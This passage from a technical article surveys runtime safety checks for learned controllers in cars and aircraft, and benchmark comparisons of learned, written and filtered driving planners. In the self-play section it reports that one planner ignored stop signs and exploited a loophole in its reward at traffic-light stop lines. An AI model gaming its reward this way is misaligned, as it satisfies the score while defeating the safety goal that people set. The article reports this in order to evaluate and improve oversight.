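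The US Air Force's F-16 fighters use the simulation method, with a human pilot as the main controller. A system called Auto GCAS continually predicts the path the aircraft would take in one standard recovery, rolling its wings level and pulling up, and compares that path with a map of the terrain. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out during a hard turn, and the aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS took over and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The check did not depend on why the pilot had stopped flying, so the system would have reacted the same way to a faulty neural network.

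### Changing a command as little as possible

Switching to a fallback can be abrupt. The car might brake hard when easing off slightly would have been enough. If the decision module returns control as soon as the danger has passed, the two controllers may alternate rapidly, which engineers call chatter. Auto GCAS avoids this by holding its recovery until the aircraft is on a safe course.

A control barrier function allows smaller corrections. It is a function $h$ of the machine's state that measures the safety margin. It is negative in unsafe states and zero or positive in safe ones, the opposite of the sign convention for the barrier certificates described earlier. A filter permits only commands for which

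$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -a\,h$$

where $a$ is a positive constant. Far from the limit, $h$ is large and may fall quickly. Near the limit it may fall only slowly, and at zero it may not fall at all. From the permitted commands, the filter picks the one closest to the main controller's request.

Take a machine on a rail whose position $x$ must not exceed 10, with a controller that sets its speed $u$ directly, so $dx/dt = u$. The margin is $h = 10 - x$, and it changes at the rate $-u$. The condition becomes

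$$u \le a\,(10 - x)$$

At $x = 9$ with $a = 0.5$, the highest permitted speed is 0.5. The filter cuts a requested speed of 2 to 0.5 but leaves a request of 0.3 unchanged. If the main controller keeps requesting 2, the margin shrinks from 1 to 0.37 after two seconds and 0.14 after four, but never reaches zero.

The value of $a$ determines how early the filter intervenes. With $a = 0.5$, it starts to cut a requested speed of 2 at $x = 6$, and with $a = 2$, only at $x = 9$. A large value interferes less but can break the guarantee on a real computer, which updates its commands at intervals. With $a = 20$, the filter permits a speed of 20 at $x = 9$. If it updates ten times a second, a machine moving at that speed would reach $x = 11$ by the next update.

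Cars and aircraft have inertia, so their controllers set acceleration instead of speed. The simple margin $10 - x$ then fails, because its rate of change depends only on the current speed, which no command can alter instantly. The function has to include the stopping distance. For a vehicle at distance $d$ from an obstacle, approaching at speed $v$ and able to brake at 1 m/s², the example in Hobbs and colleagues amounts to

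$$h = 2d - v^2$$

This is positive while the vehicle can still stop with room to spare. When $h$ reaches zero, the condition permits only full braking. Finding a good $h$ is therefore much the same task as finding the recoverable states for Simplex, and the proof depends on the same assumptions about the machine and its sensors.

When the filter must adjust several commands, such as steering and braking, it solves a small optimisation problem in every cycle. Hobbs and colleagues report that this gives smooth commands but requires more computing. However, *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* lists chatter among the drawbacks of safety filters and presents Simplex as an alternative for systems with limited computing power. The smoothness may depend on the implementation.

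### Shields for rules about discrete situations

Some rules concern distinct situations, such as whether a traffic light is red or which controller is active, instead of continuous quantities. Engineers can enforce these rules with a shield, which lists the permitted actions in every situation. A program calculates the list by working backwards from the situations that break a rule.

For example, a car moves in steps, at a speed of 0 to 3 cells per step. At each step it can raise its speed by one, lower it by one or keep it, and it then moves at the new speed. It must not cross a stop line while the light is red. If the car is at the line at speed 3, even slowing to 2 takes it across, so the program marks this situation as lost. It also marks speed 2 at the line, because slowing to 1 still takes the car across. Next it looks for situations in which every action leads to a lost one or across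 the line, such as speed 3 two cells before the line, where braking brings the car to the line at speed 2. The program repeats this search until it finds nothing more to mark.

In every remaining situation, at least one action leads to another remaining situation, and the shield permits only actions that do. If the car is three cells from the line at speed 2, speeding up would bring it to the line at speed 3, so the shield forbids speeding up. The network can still choose to hold the car's speed or slow it down. If other road users move too, the program marks a situation as lost whenever some combination of their moves would defeat every action the car could take.

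Shields are limited by the number of situations they must cover. Six quantities with 100 possible values each give a trillion combinations. Shields are therefore better suited to traffic-light rules and mode switching than to choosing exact paths.

Researchers also use shields during reinforcement learning to stop a network from taking dangerous actions while it explores. Chae and colleagues' braking network learned partly from stored collisions, which a shield would have prevented. A network trained behind a shield may never learn to avoid what the shield blocks, so removing the shield later could be dangerous.

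### A formula for following distance

Mobileye's Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) applies the same reasoning to traffic. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) start from the premise that no car can guarantee it will never be in a crash, because a car surrounded by other vehicles can't stop them from driving into it. It could avoid such situations only by staying off the road. RSS therefore aims only to ensure that the car never causes a crash. It turns five informal rules, such as "Right-of-way is given, not taken," into formulas.

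For one car following another, the minimum gap is

$$d_{\min} = \max\left(0,\; v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_r} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}\right)$$

Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, $\rho$ is the rear car's response time, and $a$ is its maximum acceleration before it responds. The rear car then brakes at $b_r$ or harder, while the front car brakes at no more than $b_f$. The first three terms add up to the farthest the rear car can travel before it stops, and the last term is the shortest distance in which the front car can stop. If the front car is stationary and the response time is 0.1 seconds, this is the same calculation as for the lorry.

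The proof covers the worst case, in which the front car brakes as hard as the formula allows and the rear car accelerates until it responds. Because the rear car's assumed braking is gentler, the gap is smallest either at the start or when both cars have stopped. An initial gap larger than $d_{\min}$ prevents a collision in both cases.

Both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h) in these examples, and the rear car may accelerate at 2 m/s² before responding.

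| Response time | Rear car's braking | Front car's braking | Required gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 40.4 m |
| 0.5 s | 6 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 22.0 m |
| 0.3 s | 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 34.1 m |
| 0.5 s | 4 m/s² | Stops instantly | 65.4 m |

Anyone can read the formula and see why the gap changes, but the mathematics doesn't determine which row is right. A car that keeps a 22-metre gap because it expects to brake at 6 m/s² might manage only 4 m/s² on a wet road and, in the worst case, hit the car in front at about 44 km/h. Assuming the worst about everything would require a 65-metre gap at this speed, which would obstruct traffic and encourage other drivers to cut in. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulation should set these values because they define what drivers may assume about one another.

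Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, shows how RSS fits into Simplex. The decision module checks the distance formula, and the fallback carries out the braking that the proof assumes. Each scenario, such as following, merging or crossing, needs its own rule and proof, and there are a huge number of scenarios. An incomplete set of rules is still useful in this design because the check can enforce the rules that exist. In scenarios without a rule, the main controller operates without a guarantee.

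Hasuo also warned that people could make mistakes in such proofs, which at the time existed only on paper. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) then used the theorem prover KeYmaera X to prove that cars obeying RSS don't collide along the direction of the lane. It also translated the model into runnable code in a way that preserves the proof.

### When the check relies on learned perception

The RSS formula needs the position and speed of the car in front, which usually come from a neural network. If that network misses a stopped lorry, the check has no distance to test and lets the car continue. The proof remains valid, but its assumption that the state is known is false. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) note in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* that perception errors inevitably carry over into any explicit description of the scene built from perception.

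A larger margin can compensate for inaccurate measurements, but no margin can compensate for a car that is missing from the data. If the position of the car in front could be wrong by 1 metre and its speed by 0.5 m/s, adding 2.2 metres to the 40.4-metre gap covers both errors.

Designers usually respond by giving the check its own sensors. The check can also have a simpler task than the planner. A planner needs to know whether an object is a pedestrian to predict what it will do, but an emergency check can be limited to detecting whether something solid is in the way, which lidar can do without recognising the object. Engineers can come much closer to writing a complete requirement for this than for recognising pedestrians, which nobody can fully specify. The check still can't predict whether someone at the kerb is about to step out.

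Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose at least two independent sensing subsystems for every object, and say that about 100,000 hours of driving data would be enough to support a rate of one fatality per billion hours. If each subsystem fails in one hour out of 32,000, and the failures are independent, both fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. Testing each subsystem to the one-in-32,000 rate takes about 95,000 hours without a failure.

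The result holds only if the camera and radar fail independently. If 1% of camera failures coincide with a radar failure, perhaps because heavy spray affects both, the two fail together about once every 3.2 million hours, which is more than 300 times the target rate.

### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Knight and Leveson reported their test of 27 separately written programs in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote the programs to the same specification, for a simplified missile-defence problem. Six programs never failed, and each of the others was right more than 99% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 of the million inputs, far more than would be expected if they failed independently, and as many as eight failed on the same input. The programmers tended to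 go wrong on the same difficult cases, sometimes through the same mistake and sometimes through different ones.

Neural networks trained on similar data can have the same problem. *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026), a company's account of its own product, makes the related point that a second model used as a reviewer often shares the first one's blind spots. Waymo's partly learned check may have this weakness too.

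The experiment is weaker evidence against Simplex, because all 27 programmers were solving the same problem, whereas a Simplex fallback solves an easier one. Sha (2001) questioned the belief that diverse software is necessarily more robust and proposed "using simplicity to control complexity" instead. A braking rule that fits on one page doesn't need to fail independently of the network if engineers can prove it correct. They still need to examine what the rule and the network share, such as sensors, maps and written requirements. If the requirements omit reversing lorries, both the network and the check may handle them badly.

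The written check and the learned controller may also share a computer. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the guarantee no longer holds if an operating system crash stops the fallback or the decision module. Sha and colleagues had the operating system keep the controllers' memory separate and give the safety controller priority, so that a runaway main controller couldn't use up all the processor time. They also built a three-computer version that could tolerate the complete failure of one computer. A check that shares a chip with the network, as Nvidia's may, has a similar weakness.

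Physical damage can also affect both controllers. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha explain in *RSimplex* that a physical failure may change how the machine moves, so that a fallback designed for the intact machine no longer works. For example, a burst tyre could invalidate the braking figures used in every calculation in this section.

### Interventions that nobody needed

A safe check can still be unusable if it wrongly rejects too many proposals. If it examines ten proposals a second and wrongly rejects one in a million, it will intervene unnecessarily about once every 28 hours of driving. With 1,000 cars on the road, that is about 36 unnecessary interventions per hour, and hard braking in traffic can itself cause a crash.

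Some of these interventions occur because the calculated safe set leaves out states that are in fact safe. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a mass-spring-damper system, where the check uses a Lyapunov function to define the set of states it treats as safe. That set covers about 69% of the admissible states. Some of the remaining states are also safe, but the check would still intervene there. Better calculations can enlarge the set, but they become harder as the number of variables grows.

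The F-16 team put "do no harm" and "do not interfere" ahead of "prevent collisions" in its requirements. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and started a recovery when they felt it was necessary. The developers concluded from this that an automatic recovery would not be a nuisance if it began within 1.5 seconds of the last possible moment. One pilot said that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots switch the system off. Pilots can also select a mode with smaller margins for low flying.

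Intervening later reduces false alarms but leaves less margin for prediction errors. Filters help by making many interventions milder. A passenger may barely notice a filter cutting the car's speed by 1 km/h, even if the cut was unnecessary.

### Where the fallback has nowhere safe to go

Simplex needs a condition that the machine can reach and then stay in safely. Hobbs and colleagues note that ground vehicles can often stop, while aeroplanes that can't hover need a safe circle to fly and spacecraft need a safe orbit. Stopping is usually good enough for a car on a quiet street, but a car stopped in a motorway lane is in danger of being hit from behind. Under RSS, a lorry driver who hit it would probably be to blame, but the car's passengers could still be hurt.

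Getting to the hard shoulder is safer, but the fallback would have to find the shoulder, detect vehicles in the lanes between and predict whether they will make room. It would therefore need much of the perception, prediction and planning that made the main controller impossible to verify. Hasuo describes an extension of RSS that permits swerving as well as braking, which lets the car follow more closely, but the car must also detect what is in the next lane before it swerves.

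Developers can make the fallback's task easier by limiting the operating domain, for example to roads with a continuous hard shoulder and to the lane beside it. Otherwise they may need a second full driving system as the fallback, which brings back the problems of testing and shared faults. For motorway driving, I would therefore put much less weight on a Simplex proof that ends with a stopped car than on the same proof for a delivery robot.

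### Checking the assumptions during operation

Some recent designs test the proof's assumptions while the machine is running. *Slow Down, Move Over* derives monitors from its formal model to check whether simulated cars move as the model predicts. A similar monitor in a real car could compare the commanded braking with the measured deceleration. If the car slowed at only 4 m/s² where the formula assumed 6, it could increase its following distance from 22 to 40.4 metres. However, the monitor might detect the weaker braking too late if the first hard stop of the day is an emergency.

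Zheng and colleagues recommend that learned perception components report "unknown" when their inputs are outside the conditions they were designed for, instead of passing on a doubtful answer as fact. The decision module could then slow the car down. This helps with failures that the component can detect, but a network that gives a wrong answer with high confidence will not report "unknown".

*Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) describes a way to check learned barrier functions while the machine runs. Proving that such a function is valid everywhere can take too much computation, most of it spent on states the machine will never visit. With 100 grid points for each of six variables, a full check would cover a trillion points, while a check along one path might need about 100.

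Nobody knows the machine's exact path in advance, so the monitor calculates a region that must contain the path over the next few moments and verifies the function only there. If it finds a possible violation, it issues a warning that can trigger a fallback. For a vehicle that needs 3 seconds to stop and a monitor that takes a reading every 0.1 seconds, each calculation must cover the next 3.2 seconds and finish before the next reading. In a simulated satellite rendezvous, the monitor detected violations with little extra computation.

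The guarantee holds only if the predicted region contains the machine's actual motion, which depends on a correct model and accurate sensors. Predicting further ahead makes the region larger and false alarms more likely. The monitor only provides a warning in time for a fallback to act, so someone still has to design a fallback that works from wherever the machine is at that moment.

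## Experiments that compare learned, written and mixed controllers

A proof about a runtime check shows what the check prevents, but not how well the car drives the rest of the time or how much the check reduces its progress. Researchers can measure both by keeping the task the same and changing only how they build the controller, which is hard to do with a fleet on public roads.

Most comparisons of driving planners use one of three public benchmarks. In nuPlan, the simulator gives the planner the exact position of every road user, and a standard written controller carries out the plan. The test therefore covers prediction and planning but not perception or low-level control. NAVSIM also tests perception by supplying recorded camera images, but it scores plans that cover only the next few seconds. Bench2Drive runs a complete driving system in the artificial towns of the CARLA simulator.

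### The written planner that won in 2023

nuPlan takes scenes from 1,300 hours of recorded driving and simulates 15 seconds from each. In replayed mode, other road users repeat their recorded movements whatever the tested car does. In reactive mode, other vehicles set their acceleration with the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula from 2000:

$$\text{acceleration} = a\,\big[\,1 - (v/u)^k - (m/d)^2\,\big]$$

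Here $v$ is the vehicle's speed, $u$ its target speed, $d$ the gap to the vehicle ahead, $m$ a safety margin, $a$ the maximum acceleration and $k$ an exponent that developers choose. If $a$ is 1 m/s² and $k$ is 4, a car at half its target speed accelerates at 0.69 m/s² when the gap is twice the margin and brakes at 3.1 m/s² when the gap is half the margin. The tested planner gets up to 100 points per scene for progress, comfort, obeying the speed limit and staying clear of collisions. A collision that is the planner's fault usually reduces the scene's score to zero.

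*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) tested the hand-written Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) as a planner on 1,118 scenes. In reactive traffic, IDM scored 77 and the best of three existing learned planners scored 72. In replayed traffic, IDM scored 76 and the best learned planner scored 73.

The team then built a better written planner, PDM-Closed. It combines five target speeds with three positions in the lane to get 15 candidate paths. It simulates each path for four seconds, assuming that all other road users keep their current speed and direction, and picks the one with the highest score. If even that path leads to a collision within two seconds, the car brakes hard. PDM-Closed scored 92 and 93. A version with a learned component that adjusted only the distant part of the path beat 24 other entries in the 2023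 nuPlan competition.

The learned planners did badly largely because their developers had trained them to predict what a human driver would do next, which turned out to be a different skill from driving. Dauner and colleagues trained a small network that predicted human paths better than any other planner in the study. When it had to drive, it scored only 54 and 50, because its small errors added up until the car left the road.

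The test also suited PDM-Closed in two ways. The planner's internal scoring "closely resembles" nuPlan's official score, as the team acknowledged, and in reactive mode the other cars follow the same formula that PDM-Closed uses for its proposals.

### Practice instead of imitation

Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues trained a planner at Apple without any recorded human driving (*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, 2025). Their simulator, Gigaflow, puts up to 150 road users on a map. One network of six million weights drives them all and learns from what happens to each, a method called self-play. A full training run covers 1.6 billion km and takes less than ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors.

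People still wrote the reward, which gives points for reaching a destination and deducts them for collisions, running red lights and harsh manoeuvres. The team varied the size of each term between simulated drivers, so the network was trained among cautious drivers as well as some who ran red lights or drove against the traffic.

In nuPlan's reactive mode, the Gigaflow planner scored 93.8, against about 92 for PDM-Closed, although it had never trained on nuPlan's maps or recordings. It had 15 collisions in 1,118 scenes. Its developers examined each one and judged nine unavoidable, for example because another road user appeared inside the car's outline. In four others, a pedestrian walked into the car while it was stopped or swerving, and in the remaining two, another driver ran a red light. On another simulator, Waymax, the developers judged that the planner could have avoided five of its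 187 collisions. These are the developers' own judgements, but they published videos of every case.

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also report an average of 17.5 years of continuous driving between incidents in simulation. If the other drivers in that simulation were copies of the same network, as they were in training, real traffic would be a harder test. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) reports worse results on CARLA and Waymax with a similar method, used by researchers preparing to test a self-play planner in Tartu, Estonia. Their planner ignored stop signs, exploited a loophole in the reward at traffic-light stop lines, and relied too much on other vehicles to cooperate.

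Training on a wider variety of maps can greatly reduce collisions. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), planners trained on 100 maps caused collisions in 28.9% of tests with IDM traffic, while planners trained on 50,000 maps caused them in 3.8%. Adding 30 minutes of human driving data to the 100 maps reduced the rate to 16.8%, but adding three hours reduced it only to 21.8%.

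### Where learned planners stand in 2026

Xiaomi's *DriveZero* (2026) reports higher nuPlan scores. Its planner, DriveRL, has 5.7 million weights, which were initialized at random and trained by reinforcement learning in simulated traffic. The table lists its scores beside those of older planners. The "hard" scenes are a separate set.

| Planner | Type | Replayed | Reactive | Hard, replayed | Hard, reactive |
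|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded human path | Replay | 93.5 | 80.3 | 86.0 | 68.8 |
| IDM | Written | 75.6 | 77.3 | 56.2 | 62.3 |
| PDM-Closed | Written | 92.8 | 92.1 | 65.1 | 75.2 |
| Diffusion Planner | Learned from human driving | 89.9 | 82.8 | 76.0 | 69.2 |
| Gigaflow | Learned by self-play | – | 93.8 | – | – |
| DriveRL | Learned in simulation | 95.2 | 94.3 | 90.0 | 89.2 |

Learned planning has clearly overtaken PDM-Closed on this benchmark. On the hard scenes, DriveRL leads by 25 points in replayed traffic and 14 in reactive traffic. It is less certain that learned planning beats written planning in general. *PC-Diffuser* (Ku and Lyu, 2026) describes the hard set as a selection of scenes in which rule-based planners struggle, so written planners start at a disadvantage there. PDM-Closed also dates from 2023 and chooses from only 15 candidate paths, while Xiaomi trained DriveRL for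 21 hours on 96 graphics processors. A written planner developed for three more years might do much better.

On the main NAVSIM test, PDM-Closed scores 89.1 when it receives the true positions of all objects. DriveZero, Xiaomi's camera-based planner, scores 94.8, the same as the recorded human driver, and a version with more training data scores 95.3. DriveZero matches the human's overall score by driving faster and crashing slightly more. It gets 99.0 out of 100 for avoiding collisions and 93.1 for progress, while the human gets 100 and 87.5. Replaying the human's path also can't reveal the human's mistakes if nobody crashed during the recording.

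NAVSIM's score, the Predictive Driver Model Score, takes its name and method from the family of planners that includes PDM-Closed. DriveZero proposes 64 paths, and a second part of the network, trained to predict each component of that score, picks one. A good result therefore shows that a learned system can satisfy one written definition of good driving, including any gaps in that definition. For example, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues point out that nuPlan's score ignores red lights. CARLA, by contrast, penalizes running a red light nearly as heavily as hitting another vehicle.

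A harder NAVSIM test also starts the car from slightly displaced positions. When given true object positions, PDM-Closed, a written planner from 2023, narrowly beats DriveRL, 56.6 to 55.6. DriveRL is better at avoiding collisions in the displaced scenes, where it scores 94.4 against 90.5 for PDM-Closed, but it falls behind overall because it scores lower on progress and on one of the comfort measures. Someone choosing a planner for a real car would probably weigh these measures differently from the overall score.

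DriveZero learned to drive from images by copying DriveRL, which sees exact positions. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports that a camera-based network that learned from such a teacher passed a driving score of 60 in about 3,000 times fewer steps than one that learned from images by trial and error.

### Changing the other drivers

IDM vehicles follow the centre of their lane and respond mainly to the vehicle ahead. At a junction, one may drive straight into the path of a turning car. *nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) replaced them with vehicles controlled by a neural network trained to behave like recorded traffic. These vehicles can yield or edge around an obstacle. The planners and the main score stayed the same.

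On the hard scenes, PDM-Closed fell from 75.2 to 67.3, while Diffusion Planner rose from 68.8 to 75.7 and PlanTF, another learned planner, rose from 60.3 to 73.4. PDM-Closed dropped from first to last of the three although no planner had changed, so its earlier lead on these scenes must have depended on the simulated traffic. On a random selection of scenes, PDM-Closed stayed ahead of Diffusion Planner, 90.6 to 88.5.

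Replaying the recorded human path scored 68.8 on the hard scenes among IDM vehicles and 85.9 among the learned ones, which suggests that the learned vehicles behave more like the traffic in the recording. That makes the new traffic more realistic, but it also favors planners that imitate recorded drivers. Xiaomi's team saw the opposite bias with IDM traffic, which they think is why self-play training added little to DriveRL's nuPlan scores. They still use self-play training for the version they deploy on real roads.

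The ranking changes again in hostile traffic. *CrashDojo* (2026) generates vehicles that provoke accidents on nuPlan maps. Two learned planners came into contact with the targeted vehicle in 34.5% of 200 runs, and three written planners did so in 9.7% of 300 runs. A rival method for generating such traffic produced the same rates. The gap strongly favours written planners, but contact doesn't mean the planner was at fault. The two learned planners were Diffusion Planner and the similar Flow Planner, so the result is little evidence about planners that learned by self-play.

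### Putting a written filter on a learned planner

Waymo hasn't published how many proposals its validation layer rejects, or what would have happened without the layer. Researchers can measure both in simulation experiments on smaller systems.

Ku and Lyu added a hand-written filter to Diffusion Planner, which starts with a random path and refines it in steps. The filter corrects the path at every step. It treats each vehicle as a capsule, a line with rounded ends, and applies a control barrier condition (see the previous section) to the distance between capsules. The filter may change the car's speed but not its steering, so that the car can't avoid one vehicle by swerving towards another.

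Diffusion Planner crashed in 68 scenes from nuPlan's standard set. Adding the filter cut its crash rate in those scenes to 10.3%, while five other ways of adding safety constraints left it at 74% to 89%. In one example, a filter that could also steer sent the car into the oncoming lane.

A set made up of the planner's failures can show only improvement, because it leaves out every scene where the filter might cause a new crash. On the full set, which is a better test, the overall score rose from 0.83 to 0.88 out of 1, and on the hard scenes it rose from 0.69 to 0.78. These scores include progress, so the filter's benefits outweighed any progress it lost, but Ku and Lyu don't report that loss separately.

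The experiments show that a filter can be too cautious. The filter normally ignores vehicles that neither the planner's path nor its predictions bring close to the car. When it had to consider every vehicle, including those in the oncoming lane, the score on the 68 scenes fell from 0.59 to 0.47 because the car held back unnecessarily, and the crash rate didn't improve. Filtering also slowed planning. Correcting every step took five times as long as running the planner alone, so the system could make about two plans per second. Correcting only the finished path took 1.5 times as long, but the car crashed in 16.9% of the scenes.

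Ku and Lyu attribute the remaining crashes to IDM vehicles that sometimes close in on the car from all sides. Their safety proof for the filter also has a gap, because it relies on the car always being able to keep its distance by choosing a speed of zero. That is true only if the other vehicles stand still and the car can stop instantly.

*Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (2026) added a layer that refines and executes the paths of VAD, a learned planner, and measured collisions and progress separately on Bench2Drive. Over 220 routes, collisions fell from 117 to 97, and the average share of each route completed rose by 15.8 percentage points. Because the car drove farther, collisions per kilometre fell more steeply, from 8.19 to 5.62.

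The researchers then tested the car on 36 of the routes with parts of the layer removed. Without the test for whether the car's outline would overlap another object, the car drove almost exactly as far but had 17 collisions instead of 10. Without the term that rewards progress, it completed an average of 58% of each route but had 2 collisions, so this version would look best if only collisions were counted.

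VAD is a weak starting point, however. In other tests it scores about 42 out of 100 on Bench2Drive, where several learned planners now score more than 80. Such a layer may improve a strong planner very little. DriveRL gives some idea of the effect on a top planner. Xiaomi's team let it compare up to 64 possible next actions by simulating each for five steps, with other road users following a simple formula. This is close to PDM-Closed's method, except that a network supplies the proposals and part of the scoring. The change raised DriveRL's average nuPlan score by 0.56 points.

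### Written rules that shape training

Engineers can also use written rules to train a network but leave the rules out of the finished car. *Data-Driven Risk Fields for Safer End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach with a system called DRiF.

Their training program samples 300 points on the road around the car in each recorded frame and compares them in pairs. Written rules decide which point is riskier. A point where the car and another road user would be at the same moment ranks above one where their paths cross at different times, and that ranks above one that another road user will merely occupy. The network predicts a risk value $r$ for each point. If the rules rank point $i$ as riskier than point $j$, the training program adds this penalty:

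$$\max\left(0,\; \gamma - (r_i - r_j)\right)$$

Suppose $\gamma$ is 1, and the network gives a score of 0.2 to a point where the car would meet a pedestrian and 0.5 to an empty stretch of lane. The penalty is 1.3, and it disappears once the pedestrian's point scores at least 1 higher than the empty lane. The rules only need to rank the points by risk, without specifying how much riskier one is. Training on these rankings gave a driving score of 88.8 on Bench2Drive, compared with 85.7 for the unmodified planner, TransFuser++. Training the network to reproduce numerical risk scores instead gave 85.4.

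With the rules, routes with at least one collision fell from 50 to 35 out of 220, and the car drove slightly faster relative to the surrounding traffic. The rules needed no computing time in the car.

These figures come only from the version that takes four successive frames as input, and the full results are weaker. In the one-frame version, DRiF had collisions on 56 routes and TransFuser++ on 45. Over both versions together, the totals were 91 for DRiF and 95 for TransFuser++. The 15-route difference in the four-frame version is also small enough that chance could account for a good part of it. Tian and colleagues report that removing the risk labels lowers the score to 62.4. That is far below the score of the unmodified TransFuser++, so something else in their training procedure must have hurt the planner, and the fair comparison is between DRiF and TransFuser++.

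Rules used only in training also don't guarantee that a network will follow them on the road. *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine Tuning Vision Language Action Models* (2026) used rules from the UK Highway Code as rewards for a driving network. Compliance with two of the three rules improved substantially. For the rule that depended most on the surroundings, results kept oscillating between 8% and 16% during training, so the network's behaviour depended on when training stopped. A runtime check would apply the rule the same way after every update.

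*Learning to Explain While Planning* (2026) translates six written rules into penalties on a planner's paths, weighted 2.5 for collisions, 1.5 for missing the goal and 0.8 for discomfort. Someone still has to choose these weights, much as the developers of older planners did.

The planners with the highest scores on Bench2Drive learned by imitating PDM-Lite, a written planner that reads exact positions from the simulator. PDM-Lite scores 97.0 and has collisions on 8 of the 220 routes. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) treats that score as an upper bound for planners that imitate PDM-Lite. The gap between PDM-Lite and DRiF therefore reflects both the difficulty of perception and the performance lost in imitation, so it can't show whether learned or written planning is better.

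### Five hours and twenty miles

The standard nuPlan set contains less than five hours of driving. Bench2Drive's 220 routes are about 150 metres each, roughly 20 miles in total, and are in the same towns where planners train. Human drivers in the cities where Waymo operates have about one injury crash every 265,000 miles. Benchmark designers compensate for the small amount of driving by choosing difficult moments, so the benchmarks are useful for finding weaknesses, but nobody can convert their scores into crashes per mile. Even a planner that caused no collision in all 1,118 nuPlan scenes could have a true collision rate of up to one in 370 such scenes, by the $3/n$ rule.

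The scores also treat different collisions alike. *Safe2Drive* (2026) notes that Bench2Drive's score doesn't record whether the car tried to brake before it hit something. A car that slows to 10 km/h before hitting a pedestrian has done much better than one that hits a pedestrian at 50 km/h.

### Racing drones

In nuPlan, a standard tracker follows the planned path, so the benchmark can't be used to compare low-level controllers, but drone racing can. In *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing*, Song, Romero and colleagues (2023) compared optimal control, in which a program calculates commands from equations of the drone's motion, with a network trained by reinforcement learning. The task was to fly through a series of gates as fast as possible. The network was faster and coped better with effects missing from the equations. It reached 108 km/h and accelerations of more than 12 g after only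 minutes of training on an ordinary workstation.

The researchers attributed reinforcement learning's advantage to a better objective, not to better optimisation. The optimal controller first planned a path and then followed it closely. If a disturbance pushed the drone off that path, the controller steered back towards it, even when a new line to the next gate would have been quicker. The network was rewarded for progress through the gates, so it had no planned path to return to.

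The drone experiment is good evidence that learning can improve low-level control at the limits of a machine's performance, but weaker evidence for letting a network control a car's brakes. The drone flew a known course, an external camera system measured its position, and a crash put only the drone at risk. Staying close to a planned path is a drawback in a race, but it lets engineers check a car's path before the car follows it.

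### A fighter aircraft with safety pilots

The X-62A is a modified two-seat F-16 that can imitate other aircraft and be flown by experimental software. Learned agents began flying it in December 2022 in a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. In September 2023 they flew mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot, coming within 2,000 feet of it. DARPA and the Air Force announced in April 2024 that the programme had changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights.

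The agents chose the manoeuvres, which corresponds to planning, and written software limited what they could do. The limits were meant to prevent dangerous tactics. In a simulated contest in 2020, a learned agent had beaten an experienced F-16 pilot five times out of five, partly with head-on gun attacks that training rules forbid because of the risk of collision. Two safety pilots were aboard and could take over, but according to DARPA they never had to during the dogfights.

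Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, rode in the aircraft during an AI-controlled flight in May 2024. DARPA's follow-on programme, Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements, extends the work to combat between several aircraft beyond visual range.

The flights show that a learned planner can control a real, fast aircraft within written limits. They did not include a comparison with a written planner, and officials declined to say who won the dogfights. The 21 flights without an emergency takeover are also too few to establish a low failure rate. By the same calculation used for the nuPlan scenes, the true takeover rate could be as high as one flight in seven.

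## What an auditor can read in weights and in code

Benchmarks and test flights measure what a controller did, but an outside auditor, such as a regulator's engineer or an accident investigator, often needs to know why, because the reason determines what the controller will do at the next crossing. Evidence about the reason can come from the records a system keeps between its stages, from activity inside the network, from an explanation the model writes, or from source code. An auditor can check whether this information is accurate by comparing it with the scene, but showing that the controller acted on it requires an experiment in which someone changes the information, keeps everything else the same and sees whether the action changes.

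### Object lists and road maps

Waymo's modules output embeddings and readable records of objects, their attributes and the layout of the road. Waymo uses these records to check the car's driving, and an auditor could use them too, without understanding the weights. After a near miss at a crossing, the auditor can replay the camera and lidar recordings, mark where the pedestrian was, and check whether the records include a pedestrian at that position. Repeating this comparison over thousands of crossings would show how often the records omit a pedestrian and whether omissions are more common at night.

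If the pedestrian is missing from the list, perception probably failed. If the pedestrian is listed and the car drove on, the fault may be in prediction, planning or low-level control. Both conclusions are uncertain when the planner also receives embeddings, as it does at Waymo and GM. The embeddings may contain a pedestrian whom the list omits, or the planner may have learned to ignore a correct entry. Developers could test whether the planner uses the entry by deleting it and running the planner again with the same embeddings. If the plan stays the same, the list doesn't explain the driving, even if it describes the scene correctly. Neither company's account includes a test like this.

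If the list is the planner's only input, the experiment is unnecessary because nothing outside the list can affect the plan. This makes the list much stronger evidence, but the planner can't use any information the list leaves out.

### Small policies

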